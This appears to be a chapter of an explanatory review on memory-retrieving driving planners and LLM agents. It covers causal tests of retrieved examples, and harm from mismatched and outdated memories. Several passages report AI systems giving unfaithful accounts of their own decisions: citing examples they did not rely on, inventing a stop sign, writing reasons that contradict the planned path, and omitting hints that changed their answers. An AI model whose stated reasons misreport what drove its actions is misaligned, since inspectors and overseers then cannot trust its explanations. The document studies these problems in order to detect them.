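The instructional-video planner can't show an inspector a past case, because its stored keys don't correspond to particular videos. DriveVLA-M0 can identify the failures it retrieved, but the inspector couldn't tell from them how training on them had changed the path.

### What an inspector can do with a memory

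When an ordinary neural network makes a mistake, engineers can rarely trace it to a particular training example, because each example made only small changes to weights that are used in every situation. A planner with a memory can log the records it retrieves. If the car drove straight across the dark junction, an inspector might find in the log that it had retrieved the green-light record. The inspector could then correct or delete that record and rerun the decision in simulation.

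This requires the log to identify which version of the memory was in use, because someone may have changed it after the incident. Deleting an entry can also give a misleading result, because the search will return the next closest one. If the memory holds two nearly identical green-light records, the car may make the same mistake after the inspector deletes one. To find out whether such records caused the mistake, the inspector has to remove both, or rerun the planner with no examples.

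The log also records only what the planner received. A language model may ignore an example, or choose an action for other reasons and then cite the example because it supports that choice. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studies agents that can open the past run behind a stored lesson. It separates cases where the run changes the agent's next action from cases where it only confirms the agent's plan. Someone who sees only the citation may not be able to tell which happened.

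### What the explanation scores measure

Yuan and colleagues used three measures to compare RAG-Driver's descriptions and justifications with human-written ones. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, up to four words long in this test. METEOR also counts synonyms and related forms of a word as matches. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the collection.

Suppose the human wrote "because traffic has stopped in front", and one model generates "because traffic has started in front". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five pairs of neighbouring words. A second model generates "because the vehicles ahead are stationary". Only one of its words and none of its pairs match, even though its reason is right and the first model's is wrong. The scores are more informative when averaged over thousands of sentences, but they still measure similarity to a human's explanation.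 That explanation is also about why a human driver acted, which may not be why the planner chose its action.

Retrieval can raise these scores by supplying the wording. Each retrieved example includes a human-written description and justification. In the sample prompt that Yuan and colleagues published, both sentences in the example exactly match the ones the model should write for the current scene, so copying them would earn a perfect score. Training and testing the model without examples reduced the CIDEr score for justifications from 109.1 to 58.9, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that difference came from borrowed phrasing. The same uncertainty applies to RAG-Driver's London result.

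Yuan and colleagues also report a case in which the model attributed the car's slowing to a stop sign that did not exist. They suspect that it had learned a misleading association from limited training data. The explanation was false, but it could still reflect the real cause of the prediction if the network had mistaken something else for a stop sign, and engineers would then need to fix its perception. If the network had slowed the car for another reason and added the stop sign to the explanation afterwards, fixing its perception of signs would not change its driving.

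### Citing a traffic rule

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, which retrieves traffic rules instead of past scenarios. A model describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a search query. The system finds relevant paragraphs in local laws, driving manuals and similar documents, then picks the five closest sentences. A language model uses these to judge each action the car could take. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the retrieved safety guidelines. The model cites the rules behind each judgment, and DriveReg keeps only the actions that pass both checks.

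The test set has 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, with 360 written descriptions and 140 scenarios from real driving. The main measure is how often the verdicts on compliance and safety match the correct labels. Without the rules, the language model GPT-4o judged compliance correctly for 86% of actions in the 60 hardest written scenarios. This rose to 95% with the rules and 99% with the full DriveReg system. The corresponding figures for safety were 88%, 90% and 94%.

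These results show that giving a model the rules improves its verdicts on average, but not that the rule cited in a particular case caused the verdict. A model that correctly judged a turn to be illegal while citing an irrelevant parking rule would still get full credit. Cai and colleagues tested the search separately on 20 hard Boston scenarios, and it found all the relevant rules every time, compared with 60% for a standard keyword search. That doesn't show that the model relied on those rules to reach its verdicts.

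An earlier version of the work, by Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), comes closer to testing individual decisions. It lists the model's verdicts on single scenarios with and without the retrieved text. Without the text, the model classified a left turn on red from one one-way street into another as illegal. With the state law that permits the turn, it classified the turn as legal and safe. For slowing down to merge where a lane ends, the verdict was the same either way, so the model did not need the cited custom of merging in turn to reach it, though that custom may be a good reason for slowing down.

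Another of these scenarios shows that a text can change a verdict without properly supporting it. A car is going straight on at a T-junction with no signs. The driving manual advises making sure the other driver is yielding, even if you have the right of way. Adding this text changed the verdict on continuing at the same speed from legal to illegal. The advice is a good reason to be cautious, but it hardly makes the action illegal.

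Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove. It took about two seconds per decision with detailed reasoning and about one second when it gave only verdicts. An operator might choose the faster version and request an explanation after an incident. That explanation would come from a second run of the model, because the run that made the decision would have given no reasons.

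### Testing whether an example changed the plan

A causal test changes the retrieved example while keeping the current scene and the planner's weights the same. Engineers can remove the example, swap it for one with the opposite action, or change a detail that determines whether it applies. They then count how often the plan changes.

In each of ten invented decisions, a planner approaches a different dark junction, retrieves a record of a driver stopping at another dark junction, and decides to stop. Each time, it writes that the record is its reason. The opposite example is a record of a driver crossing a dark junction without stopping. For the changed detail, the engineers edit the original record so that the driver was stopping at a working red light.

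| Invented decisions | Repeated unchanged | Example removed | Opposite example | Working red light in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 6 and 7 | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| 8 and 9 | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Stop |
| 10 | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| **Plans changed** | **0 of 10** | **3 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **1 of 10** |

The planner cited the record as its reason for all ten decisions, but in seven of them it would have stopped without the record. In decisions 6 and 7, it would have stopped without a good example, but a bad one would have sent it across the junction. An engineer who tested only by removing examples would wrongly conclude that the memory was harmless in both cases.

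The edited record tests whether the planner's decision depends on why the driver stopped. Stopping at a working red light doesn't show what to do at a dark junction, so the planner should behave as it would without an example. In decisions 8 and 9 it stopped anyway, so it seems to have copied the action regardless of whether the reason for it still applied.

Engineers need to repeat each decision with nothing changed because many language models generate text partly at random. If two of the ten plans had changed on repetition, three changes after removal would mean little. Ten decisions are also far too few for a real test, since three changes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the planner produces a path rather than a choice between stopping and driving on, engineers would also have to decide how far the path must move to count as a change.

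A system can also use the same comparison to choose its memories. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) runs an agent without a memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. The memory is selected only if it improves the score and the agent's behaviour stays stable when the memory is altered. Each candidate memory therefore needs several runs, which may be practical for software but would be hard to fit into a driving decision that must be made in a tenth of a second.

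### What happened when researchers changed the examples

Switching PersonaDrive's memory and giving RealDrive random examples were both swap tests of this kind. The examples clearly affected how both planners drove, but the published averages don't show how many individual decisions changed.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested software agents much more broadly, using four memory systems, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, including online shopping and simulated housework. Some memories held full records of past attempts, and others held short written lessons drawn from them. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted them or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

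The full records usually mattered. In one test, a team of agents completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks. Replacing the human-collected records with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8%, about 41 fewer tasks. Replacing the written lessons with meaningless symbols reduced it only to 77.6%, one fewer task.

The agents might have ignored the lessons because they also had full records to work from, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested a system that stores only lessons. It was less successful at tasks on websites when they removed the lessons, but did about as well when they replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols. The benefit seems to have come from having some text in that part of the prompt, whatever it contained. An inspector reading the log would find sensible advice that had little to do with the agent's success.

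The records also had little effect when the model already knew enough. On one set of questions that required combining several facts, an agent with a memory answered 62% correctly, and 63% to 65% when its records were changed in various ways.

These experiments measured success rather than changes in decisions. If changing the memory made an agent fail ten tasks it had previously completed and complete ten it had failed, at least 20 decisions would have changed but the success rate would stay the same. The corruption was also mild in the published example, where the lessons remained mostly readable, so the tests with meaningless symbols are more convincing.

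An example can also cause a decision but be a poor reason for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the refund due on a cancelled order. It gave a total from the list of orders and failed the task, citing a stored lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. Without the lessons, it opened an order's details and gave the right amount. The cited lesson therefore seems to have influenced the decision, although a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

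For driving, these results favour storing full scenarios over lessons alone, at least if the memory is meant to explain decisions. Researchers still need to repeat the tests on driving planners, because a record of a junction is very different from a record of an online purchase, and the planners that produce paths were trained to use examples, unlike these agents.

### Do the written reasons affect the driving?

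DiLu writes its reasons before it chooses an action. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether such reasons lead to the action, using planners without a memory. They trained language models on about 50,000 samples of real driving to write their reasoning and then predict a path. They then replaced the driving decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and let the model continue.

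The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. A version trained without camera images or written reasoning did just as well, with an open-loop score of 92.92. But a model with images and reasoning scored only 54.56 when the researchers removed the text giving the car's current state, past motion and route. The models were mostly predicting the path from how the car was already moving.

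In another test, Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. In all the outputs they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the correct turn, but the planned path went the other way. The explanation would therefore have misled a passenger about which way the car would turn.

The test only required predictions three seconds ahead, and a car's recent motion often predicts its path well over that time. Written reasons might matter more at a dark junction, where the car has to change what it is doing. However, RAG-Driver may rely on the same shortcut, because it also receives the car's recent motion and retrieval did not improve its speed predictions.

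Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared 13 models on questions about what was influencing a car's behaviour. At a green light, for instance, the light is affecting the car now, a pedestrian at the kerb would affect it by stepping out, and a parked car may have no effect. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 45.8%. Models that answered more questions correctly were hardly any better at predicting the car's path. How well a model answers questions about causes is therefore a poor guide to how well it drives, although this comparison provides little evidence about any single decision. Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning in a single scene with contradictory versions, and some of the models' paths stayed exactly the same.

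The opposite failure also occurs, when a model's written reasons omit something in the prompt that changed its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may behave differently. A retrieved example is also a kind of hint, so an inspector who wants to know what influenced a planner should check the log of retrieved examples even if the written reasons don't mention them.

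### Do past cases help people catch mistakes?

People may treat a similar case as evidence that a decision is right. In 2020 Courtney Ford, Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane tested this in two experiments with 349 participants, using a neural network that classified handwritten digits. Participants who saw similar past cases alongside the network's answers judged its mistakes to be more correct than participants who didn't. For example, if the network reads a badly written 4 as a 9, seeing a similar-looking 9 makes the error seem reasonable.

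The green-light record could have the same effect on someone reviewing a driving decision, who might not notice that the lights are now out.

Seeing similar past cases can also help people make decisions with an AI system. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) compared explaining a system's predictions by showing similar cases with explaining them by highlighting the details that influenced each prediction. Highlighting details made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. People who saw similar cases made better decisions than those who saw highlighted details.

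These studies involved classification and prediction tasks in which people could take their time, so they don't establish how a safety driver or an accident investigator would respond. The way a system presents its cases probably matters. A reviewer who sees only the green-light record has a reason to approve of driving on, but also seeing the crossroads record, where the driver stopped, would give them a reason to look for how the two differ. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers good and bad driving decisions with one record, two conflicting records or none. They would need to count both the bad decisions that reviewers accept and the good ones they reject, because a display that made reviewers suspicious of everything would also catch more mistakes.

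## What happens when the retrieved scenario does not fit?

A retrieved example can be an accurate record of good driving and still be a poor guide if the present situation differs in a way that should change the plan. Such a difference is a mismatch. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes a separate problem, in which the lessons themselves are faulty. The best measurements of the harm from mismatches come from one open-loop driving experiment, and further evidence comes from language-model agents in software and simulated households.

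### How an example can fail to fit

Sometimes the memory has no close case. If it covers only motorways, a search at the dark junction may return a record of traffic slowing for a toll booth. The driver there braked, paid and drove on, which doesn't help the planner decide whose turn it is to cross.

A match can also be superficial, when two scenes share many features but differ in the ones that matter most, as with the record of the same junction with a green light. Such matches may help explain why Zhao and colleagues got less benefit from examples chosen by appearance than from those chosen by how the traffic was arranged.

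A much better match may still differ in one decisive detail. Suppose a record shows another dark junction with the same lanes and the same number of waiting cars, and the driver crossed when her turn came. In the current scene, a fire engine is approaching from the side with its siren on, so the car has to stay where it is, even though almost everything in the record still applies.

Retrieved examples can also conflict. In one record, the driver reaches a dark junction first and crosses first. In another, the driver arrives first but waits, because a lorry on the other road shows no sign of slowing. Both drivers are right, so the planner has to work out which record applies. Averaging them could be worse than following either. If one car crosses at 6 metres per second and the other stands still, the planner's car would creep in front of the lorry at 3 metres per second.

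### RealDrive with random examples

Ding and colleagues measured how much retrieval quality matters by giving RealDrive similar examples, random examples, ideal examples chosen using the human driver's future path, or no examples. They used recordings from Waymo, which has 487,004 training scenes, and nuScenes, which has 700. The first row of the table is for a planner trained without retrieval, and the other rows are for one trained with it.

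| Examples provided | Average collision rate, Waymo | Best-path collision rate, Waymo | Position error, Waymo | Average collision rate, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained without retrieval | 0.0043 | 0.0016 | 0.164 | 0.031 |
| None, trained with retrieval | 0.0046 | 0.0014 | 0.163 | 0.045 |
| Similar | 0.0026 | 0.0012 | 0.152 | 0.020 |
| Random | 0.0401 | 0.0015 | 0.473 | 0.064 |
| Ideal | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.069 | 0.031 |

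RealDrive proposes six paths for each scenario. The average collision rate is the share of all proposed paths that come too close to a recorded road user. The best-path rate counts a scenario only if all six paths do. (The formula for the average in the paper's appendix omits the division by six, but the reported values are too low to be totals.)

The planner proposes six paths per scenario, so it would propose 60,000 in 10,000 Waymo scenarios. About 258 of them would collide without retrieval, 156 with similar examples and 2,406 with random ones. The number of scenarios in which all six paths collided would hardly change, at 16 without retrieval, 12 with similar examples and 15 with random ones.

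Random examples therefore made many of the proposed paths dangerous but rarely left the planner without a safe one. But a car can follow only one path, and the experiment does not include a way to choose it. Choosing at random would give the average collision rate of 0.0401, while always choosing a safe path when there was one would give a rate of 0.0015. A good method of choosing could prevent most of the collisions, but the car might still drive badly. The position error measures only the proposed path closest to the human driver's, and even that path was about three times as far from the human's with random examples as with similar ones.

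Training with retrieval did not teach the network to ignore bad examples. When given random examples, it did about as badly as a network trained without retrieval, which had an average collision rate of 0.0421. Ding and colleagues trained RealDrive on similar examples, so the training did little to teach it when to disregard one. Mixing random examples into training might help, but they don't report trying it.

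The nuScenes results are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues describe ideal retrieval as an upper bound on performance, but it led to a collision rate no better than using no retrieval and worse than retrieving ordinary similar examples. Perhaps a record that matches the human driver's route is not always the best guide to avoiding other vehicles. But nuScenes has only 150 validation scenes, so a few unusual ones could also explain the difference.

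### How many mismatches cancel the benefit?

Suppose a share *p* of the retrieved examples are as bad as random ones and the rest are as good as RealDrive's usual matches. On the Waymo recordings, retrieval stops reducing collisions when

0.0026(1 − p) + 0.0401p = 0.0043

which gives p = 0.0017 / 0.0375, or about 4.5%. Random examples add about 21 times as many collisions as similar ones remove, so a single bad match cancels the benefit of 21 good ones. The same calculation for nuScenes is

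0.020(1 − p) + 0.064p = 0.031

and gives 25%. The difference between 4.5% and 25% is large enough that neither figure should serve as a general safety limit.

The calculation assumes that random examples are a fair substitute for real mismatches. They could overstate the harm, because a real search would usually find something closer than a motorway record for a car in a car park. They could also understate it, because a check could often reject a random record easily, while the green-light record looks right. The calculation also assumes that errors average linearly, so that each bad example affects only its own scenario, but in closed-loop driving one bad decision can put the car in a worse position for the next. The rate of 0.0026 already includes any poor matches RealDrive's own search returned, so *p* measures additional mismatches.

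An acceptable average collision rate can hide a serious problem in rare scenarios. Suppose one scenario in 100 is rare, and the search returns a mismatch in 1% of ordinary scenarios and 50% of rare ones. Only about 1.5% of all retrieved examples would be mismatches, and the overall collision rate, based on the Waymo figures, would be 0.0032, which is lower than without retrieval. But the rate in rare scenarios would be 0.0214, about five times the rate without retrieval.

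This is the main difficulty with using retrieval for rare scenarios. Engineers want retrieval for them because the network has seen few similar situations in training, but for the same reason the memory is likely to contain few close matches. The comparison with 0.0043 is somewhat unfair to retrieval, because a planner without it would probably also have a higher collision rate in rare scenarios. The worse a planner does without retrieval, the more mismatches there can be before retrieval stops helping. If its collision rate in rare scenarios were 0.02, for example, retrieval would help until about 46% of the examples were mismatches.

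Ding and colleagues argue that retrieval helps most in such scenarios. They took the 50 scenarios in which the planner without retrieval had the largest position errors and found that retrieval greatly reduced those errors. But choosing one planner's worst results makes almost any other planner look better, because some of those results were bad luck. The scenarios were also difficult but not necessarily new, and the memory may have held close matches for many of them. A better test would group scenarios by their distance from the nearest record and compare the collision rates with and without retrieval in each group.

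### Misleading examples in software agents

Recent studies of language-model agents have found the same kind of harm, which researchers call negative transfer. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful runs before they attempted 134 simulated household tasks. A smaller model completed 72.4% of the tasks without these records and 20.1% with them. A larger version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

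This happened because the old runs came from a version of the simulator that expected some commands in a different form, and the agents copied that form. When the researchers corrected 19 of the 877 action lines and changed nothing else in the records, success rose to 82.1% for the smaller model and 88.1% for the larger one. Only shortening the records left the smaller model at 23.1%, so their length was not the main problem. Using records collected with the current commands also raised the smaller model's success, to 79.9%.

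A third model completed 78.4% of the tasks without records and 59.7% with them. The records made it fail 38 tasks that it had completed without them and complete 13 that it had failed. The drop in the average reflects only the net loss of 25 tasks, about half of the 51 outcomes that changed.

Retrieving a procedure for the opposite goal can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested several memory systems on simulated science tasks. In one group of tasks, an agent without a memory succeeded, while an agent with a memory called Hermes followed steps for a similar-looking task with the opposite aim. The agent with Hermes scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Zhu and colleagues point out that the instructions for heating tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies have similar embeddings, because the material and most of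 the wording are the same.

Detailed records seem to be riskier than general advice when they come from a different kind of task. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents memories taken only from other kinds of programming work. Short, general insights raised the average score from 0.523 to 0.560. Full records of commands and their results raised it only to 0.534, and lowered the score on two of the six sets of tasks, from 0.315 to 0.270 and from 0.667 to 0.583. The second drop may reflect just one more failed task, because all the scores on that set are consistent with it having 12 tasks.

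This complicates the case for storing full scenarios. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that agents rely on them more than on written lessons, which makes them better explanations but also means they can do more damage when they don't fit. HiPlan, by Li, Chang and colleagues, offers a compromise by using fragments of past runs. A fragment showing how a driver worked out whose turn it was could still mislead a planner, but it wouldn't also supply the wrong path across the junction.

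Mismatches can also become more common as a memory grows. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that one retrieval system began to return irrelevant runs as its memory became cluttered, and that grouping runs with a similar structure reduced the harm. Adding records of rare scenarios therefore does not guarantee better matches elsewhere.

### When to plan without an example

The simplest precaution is to set a similarity threshold and plan without an example if no stored scenario meets it. Xing and colleagues tested four thresholds for DriveVLA-M0, using only the road layout to find similar cases. Without memory, the planner scored 91.0.

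| Minimum cosine similarity | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90.4 |
| 0.90 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 91.4 |
| 0.99 | 89.4 |

Memory helped at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 but not at 0.70, and the fall at 0.99 remains unexplained. Xing and colleagues seem to have compared the thresholds on the same scenarios they used for their main results, so 0.90 may work better on that test than on new roads.

A threshold is most useful when the memory has no close case. It does little to stop a superficial match, because such a match scores highly. With the embedding based on looks, a threshold of 0.9 would admit the green-light record and exclude the country crossroads. With the trained embedding, the same threshold would correctly do the opposite.

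The right threshold can also vary within one memory. Zhu and colleagues found that similarity scores between equivalent tasks were about 0.4 to 0.5 in one software application and about 0.8 in another. They therefore adjust the thresholds for storing new procedures to suit each group of tasks, but use a fixed minimum similarity of 0.35 for retrieval. Driving could have the same problem if motorway scenes resembled one another more than city junctions did.

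Even if a system detected every mismatch and withheld the example, a planner trained with retrieval might do worse than one trained without it. On nuScenes, RealDrive's average collision rate without examples was 0.045, compared with 0.031 for the planner that had never used retrieval. Ding and colleagues conclude that training with retrieval does not harm planning without it, which is a fair description of the position errors but not of the collision rates.

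If a perfect threshold rejected every mismatch and RealDrive then planned without an example, retrieval would remain worthwhile on the Waymo figures until about 85% of searches failed, compared with 4.5% without the threshold. On nuScenes, the limit would rise from 25% to 44%. Engineers could raise it further by switching to a separate network trained without retrieval, but they would then have two networks to store and validate. In a truly new scenario, either network would still rely on the same limited training that made retrieval attractive.

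### Judging and comparing examples

Instead of relying on the similarity score alone, a separate model could be trained to compare the retrieved record with the present scene and predict whether the old action still makes sense. It might detect, for example, that the present scene has a fire engine and the record does not. Training it would require many pairs of scenes in which a small difference changes the right action, and such pairs are hardest to collect for rare scenarios. If the model used the same camera description as the planner, and that description left out the fire engine, it would make the same mistake.

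Suppose a judge rejects 90% of mismatches and 10% of good examples, and RealDrive plans without an example after each rejection. If 5% of the retrieved examples are mismatches, the judge reduces the average collision rate on the Waymo figures from 0.0045 to 0.0031, compared with 0.0043 without retrieval. If half are mismatches, as in the imagined rare scenarios, it reduces the rate from 0.0214 to 0.0055, which is still worse than planning without retrieval. A judge that works well in ordinary driving may therefore be inadequate for rare scenarios.

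Retrieving several different examples makes the planner less dependent on any one of them. If each had an independent 10% chance of being a mismatch, two or more out of three would be mismatches only 2.8% of the time. But the mismatches are unlikely to be independent, because the same embedding is used to select all three examples. If the embedding does not capture traffic lights, the search may return three records of the junction with a green light, which would outvote a correct record of a four-way stop. Forcing the examples to differ avoids near-duplicates, but may bring in records that are less relevant or that conflict.

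Zhu and colleagues make use of such conflicts. When STRATA retrieves a procedure, it also retrieves any linked procedure with the opposite aim and warns the model not to confuse them. On the science tasks, the average score was 78.7 without these warnings and 96.7 with them. There were only 23 tasks, so if scores can range from −100 to 100, two or three tasks could account for the whole improvement. The system identifies opposites from a list of only two pairs: heating and cooling, and creating and deleting. A driving version might show the green-light record with a warning that the lights were working, but someone would first have to identify that difference as important, and the model would have to act on the warning.

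The planner could also plan twice, once with the example and once without, and compare the results. This would take RealDrive about 0.04 seconds on Ding and colleagues' desktop, based on their total timings. If the two plans agree, the example probably made little difference, although both plans could be wrong. If they disagree, the example matters, but the comparison doesn't show which plan to trust. At the dark junction, a network that has never seen unlit signals might drive on, while the plan based on the crossroads record would stop. Choosing the plan made without the example would then lose the benefit of retrieval when it was needed.

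Choosing the more cautious plan would work at the dark junction but not everywhere, since an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash. A separate program could instead predict the consequences of both plans and choose the safer one, but it should not depend on the retrieved example. DriveVLA-M0 scores its candidate paths, but it uses the retrieved cases to adjust the scoring too, so a bad match could distort both the paths and the scores.

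### What the car does if no plan can be trusted

If neither plan passes the checks, the car needs a simpler fallback behaviour that engineers have tested separately. For example, the car might slow down, keep its lane and stop at the first safe place. This fallback differs from planning without an example, which still relies on the main network, and from LiloDriver's rule-based driver, whose braking threshold can be changed by the memory.

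A fallback can limit the harm from any kind of mismatch, but only if something detects that the main plan is unsafe. A confident plan based on the green-light record might never trigger the fallback. The published tests of RealDrive, DriveVLA-M0 and VLADriver-RAG don't include a separately checked fallback, so they can't show how often one would be needed or how many collisions it would prevent.

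Stopping can also be dangerous, as the blocked intersections during the San Francisco outage showed. A shared memory could cause a similar problem. If it holds no good match for a city-wide event, every car in the fleet may reject the retrieved examples and fall back within the same few minutes, so engineers would need to test the fallback with many cars using it at once.

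## What happens when the retrieved scenario is out of date?

A retrieved example can record good driving at the car's exact location and still be wrong because something has changed. Suppose the country crossroads had stop signs on all four approaches when a driver recorded it. She stopped on the side road, then pulled out ahead of an approaching car because it had to stop too. The council has since removed the signs on the main road. A planner that follows the record today would pull out in front of a car that doesn't have to stop.

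An outdated, or stale, example is harder to notice than one that never fitted, because its lanes, hedges and traffic still match the current scene. A similarity search compares scenes rather than dates. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this effect using sentences about people and organizations, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The memory held old and new versions of 468 facts. When asked for the current version, a cosine similarity search ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time and the current one first 46% of the time. The result was close to chance because both versions name the same person and nothing in the question favours the newer one. Records of the crossroads before and after the change could be just as hard to tell apart if they differ only in two small signs.

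### Changes in the world, the car and the embedding

Some road changes last for days, such as a lane closed for roadworks, while others are permanent, such as a new priority rule. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) used recordings from a self-driving fleet in six American cities to estimate how often lane markings and pedestrian crossings change. They divided each city into squares 30 metres wide. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed over five months in Pittsburgh, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. At any moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a changed square, or roughly one changed square every 540 kilometres. These figures exclude roadworks and other temporary changes, which are far more frequent, so a planner would meet outdated records more often than this.

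The car can also change while the road stays the same. If worn brakes slow it at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 7, it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, rather than 14. A planner that copied a record of a driver who began braking 16 metres from a stopped lorry would then crash. New sensors may cause the search to miss records it used to find, because a camera with a different lens produces a different picture of the same junction.

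The embedding network is the third thing that can change. In the embedding based on looks, the green-light record has the key (3, 4) and the crossroads has (5, 0). Suppose engineers retrain the network, and the new version places the dark junction at (3, 4) instead of (4, 3). This does no harm if they also recompute the stored keys. If they forget, the planner compares the junction's position in the new embedding with keys from the old one. The green-light record then gets a similarity of 1 and the crossroads only 0.6, and both scores still look valid.

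Engineers can prevent this by saving a version number with each key and refusing to compare keys from different versions. They also need to keep the original recordings, because they can't compute a new key from the old one. DriveVLA-M0 would need more than new keys, because its memory also holds the network's internal descriptions of scenes where the network failed. After retraining, those descriptions might no longer suit the network, and it might no longer fail in some of those scenes.

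### Software agents with outdated memories

The most detailed studies of staleness concern language-model agents that remember facts about their users. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a new message makes an old one out of date without openly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second wrongly assumes so, by requesting a maintenance plan for a bicycle in daily use. The third simply asks for a commuting plan.

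The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The median among the 14 existing models and memory systems was about 9%. In scenarios like the broken leg, where one fact undermines another, Gemini recognized the outdated fact 69% of the time when asked directly. When a question assumed the outdated fact was still true, Gemini rejected the assumption only 14% of the time. This could matter for a planner, because placing an old record in its prompt as an example implies that the record is still valid.

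Better retrieval alone would not have been enough. When the memory system LightMem faced questions like the one about the commuting plan, its search returned the newer message in 67.8% of cases, but it still answered wrongly in 78.6% of those. Results also vary widely between models. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the harder half of these scenarios to a team of agents. One of the cheaper methods it compared scored 70% with Gemini 3 Flash but only 28% with a Qwen model and 22% with a DeepSeek model.

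Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, examined how a model's reliance on old facts varies with its size. They tested four Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, an outdated note was the only evidence, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This is hard to call a reasoning mistake, because nothing in the prompt showed that the note was out of date.

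The other 150 scenarios also gave the models the correct value from an authoritative source. For instance, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, while the old note puts it in Room A. The table shows how often each model followed the note when it was plain, and when Hu and Ramachandran made it as convincing as they could, partly by dating it later than the calendar entry.

| Weights in the model | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most convincing version |
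|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models were better at ignoring a plain, outdated note but more easily misled by the convincing one. To find out why, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note separately: its label, date, source and position in the prompt. A newer date increased reliance on the note by 52 to 56 percentage points in the two larger models and by 15 to 26 points in the two smaller ones. Making the date one day newer was enough to increase reliance. Removing the label that identified the text as notes also increased reliance in models of every size, while an official-sounding source had only a small effect.

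A driving memory could easily contain misleading dates. If the database stamps each record only with the date of its last edit, correcting a spelling mistake would make a two-year-old drive look recent. The record needs to store the date of the drive separately.

### Trusting the old and ignoring the new

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a record that is up to date. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a fact such as the refund a customer had agreed to changed partway through, and the agent had to use the latest value. With similarity search and GPT-4.1 mini, the memory supplied the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them (45%).

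The true figure is probably a little lower, because the automatic scoring sometimes missed a correct value when the agent wrote it in a different format. The search also often returned the old value alongside the new one, so some of the 25 failures may have involved both mistakes, with the agent ignoring the current value because it relied on the outdated one. Memory systems that replaced old values as new ones arrived did much better on these tasks overall.

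A model can reasonably decline to act on a value even when it is up to date. In a smaller test on refunds, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full transcript of earlier conversations but completed 75% of the tasks, while three other models completed all of them. It quoted the latest amount correctly, then asked for a supervisor's approval because only the customer's own statements supported the change.

Mishra and Mishra also measured the harm from outdated memories by planting them in the customer-support tasks. When they corrupted 30% of the records, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points for a memory that combined similarity search with a list of facts. This was the only loss that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The test used ten sequences of tasks for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

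At the country crossroads, the planner could follow the outdated record with four stop signs, or it could have a record of the new layout and still drive as if all four signs were there. Training it to rely more on retrieved records could make the second mistake less common but the first more common, so engineers need to measure both.

### Outdated memories in robots and on roads

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested a planner with an outdated memory in a simple simulated world. The agent had to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares, without stepping into a hole. Its memory described each square as safe or dangerous. The researchers then changed about 14% of the squares and ran GPT-4o 250 times under each condition. Although the model always received an accurate description of the whole current grid, it fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the outdated memory, compared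 with 28.0% with no memory. When the model first compared the memory with the current grid and removed the entries that disagreed, the rate dropped to 31.6%.

The current grid already showed every square, so memory could hardly help here, but it could do harm. On a road, a record might include something the car can't yet see, such as a queue around a bend. The models found it much harder to check the entries with pictures than with text. Sun and Zhang scored the checks using F1, which combines the share of outdated entries that the model flagged with the share of flagged entries that were in fact outdated. With pictures, the best model scored 0.89 out of 1 and the worst 0.07, although both did well when the same grids were in text.

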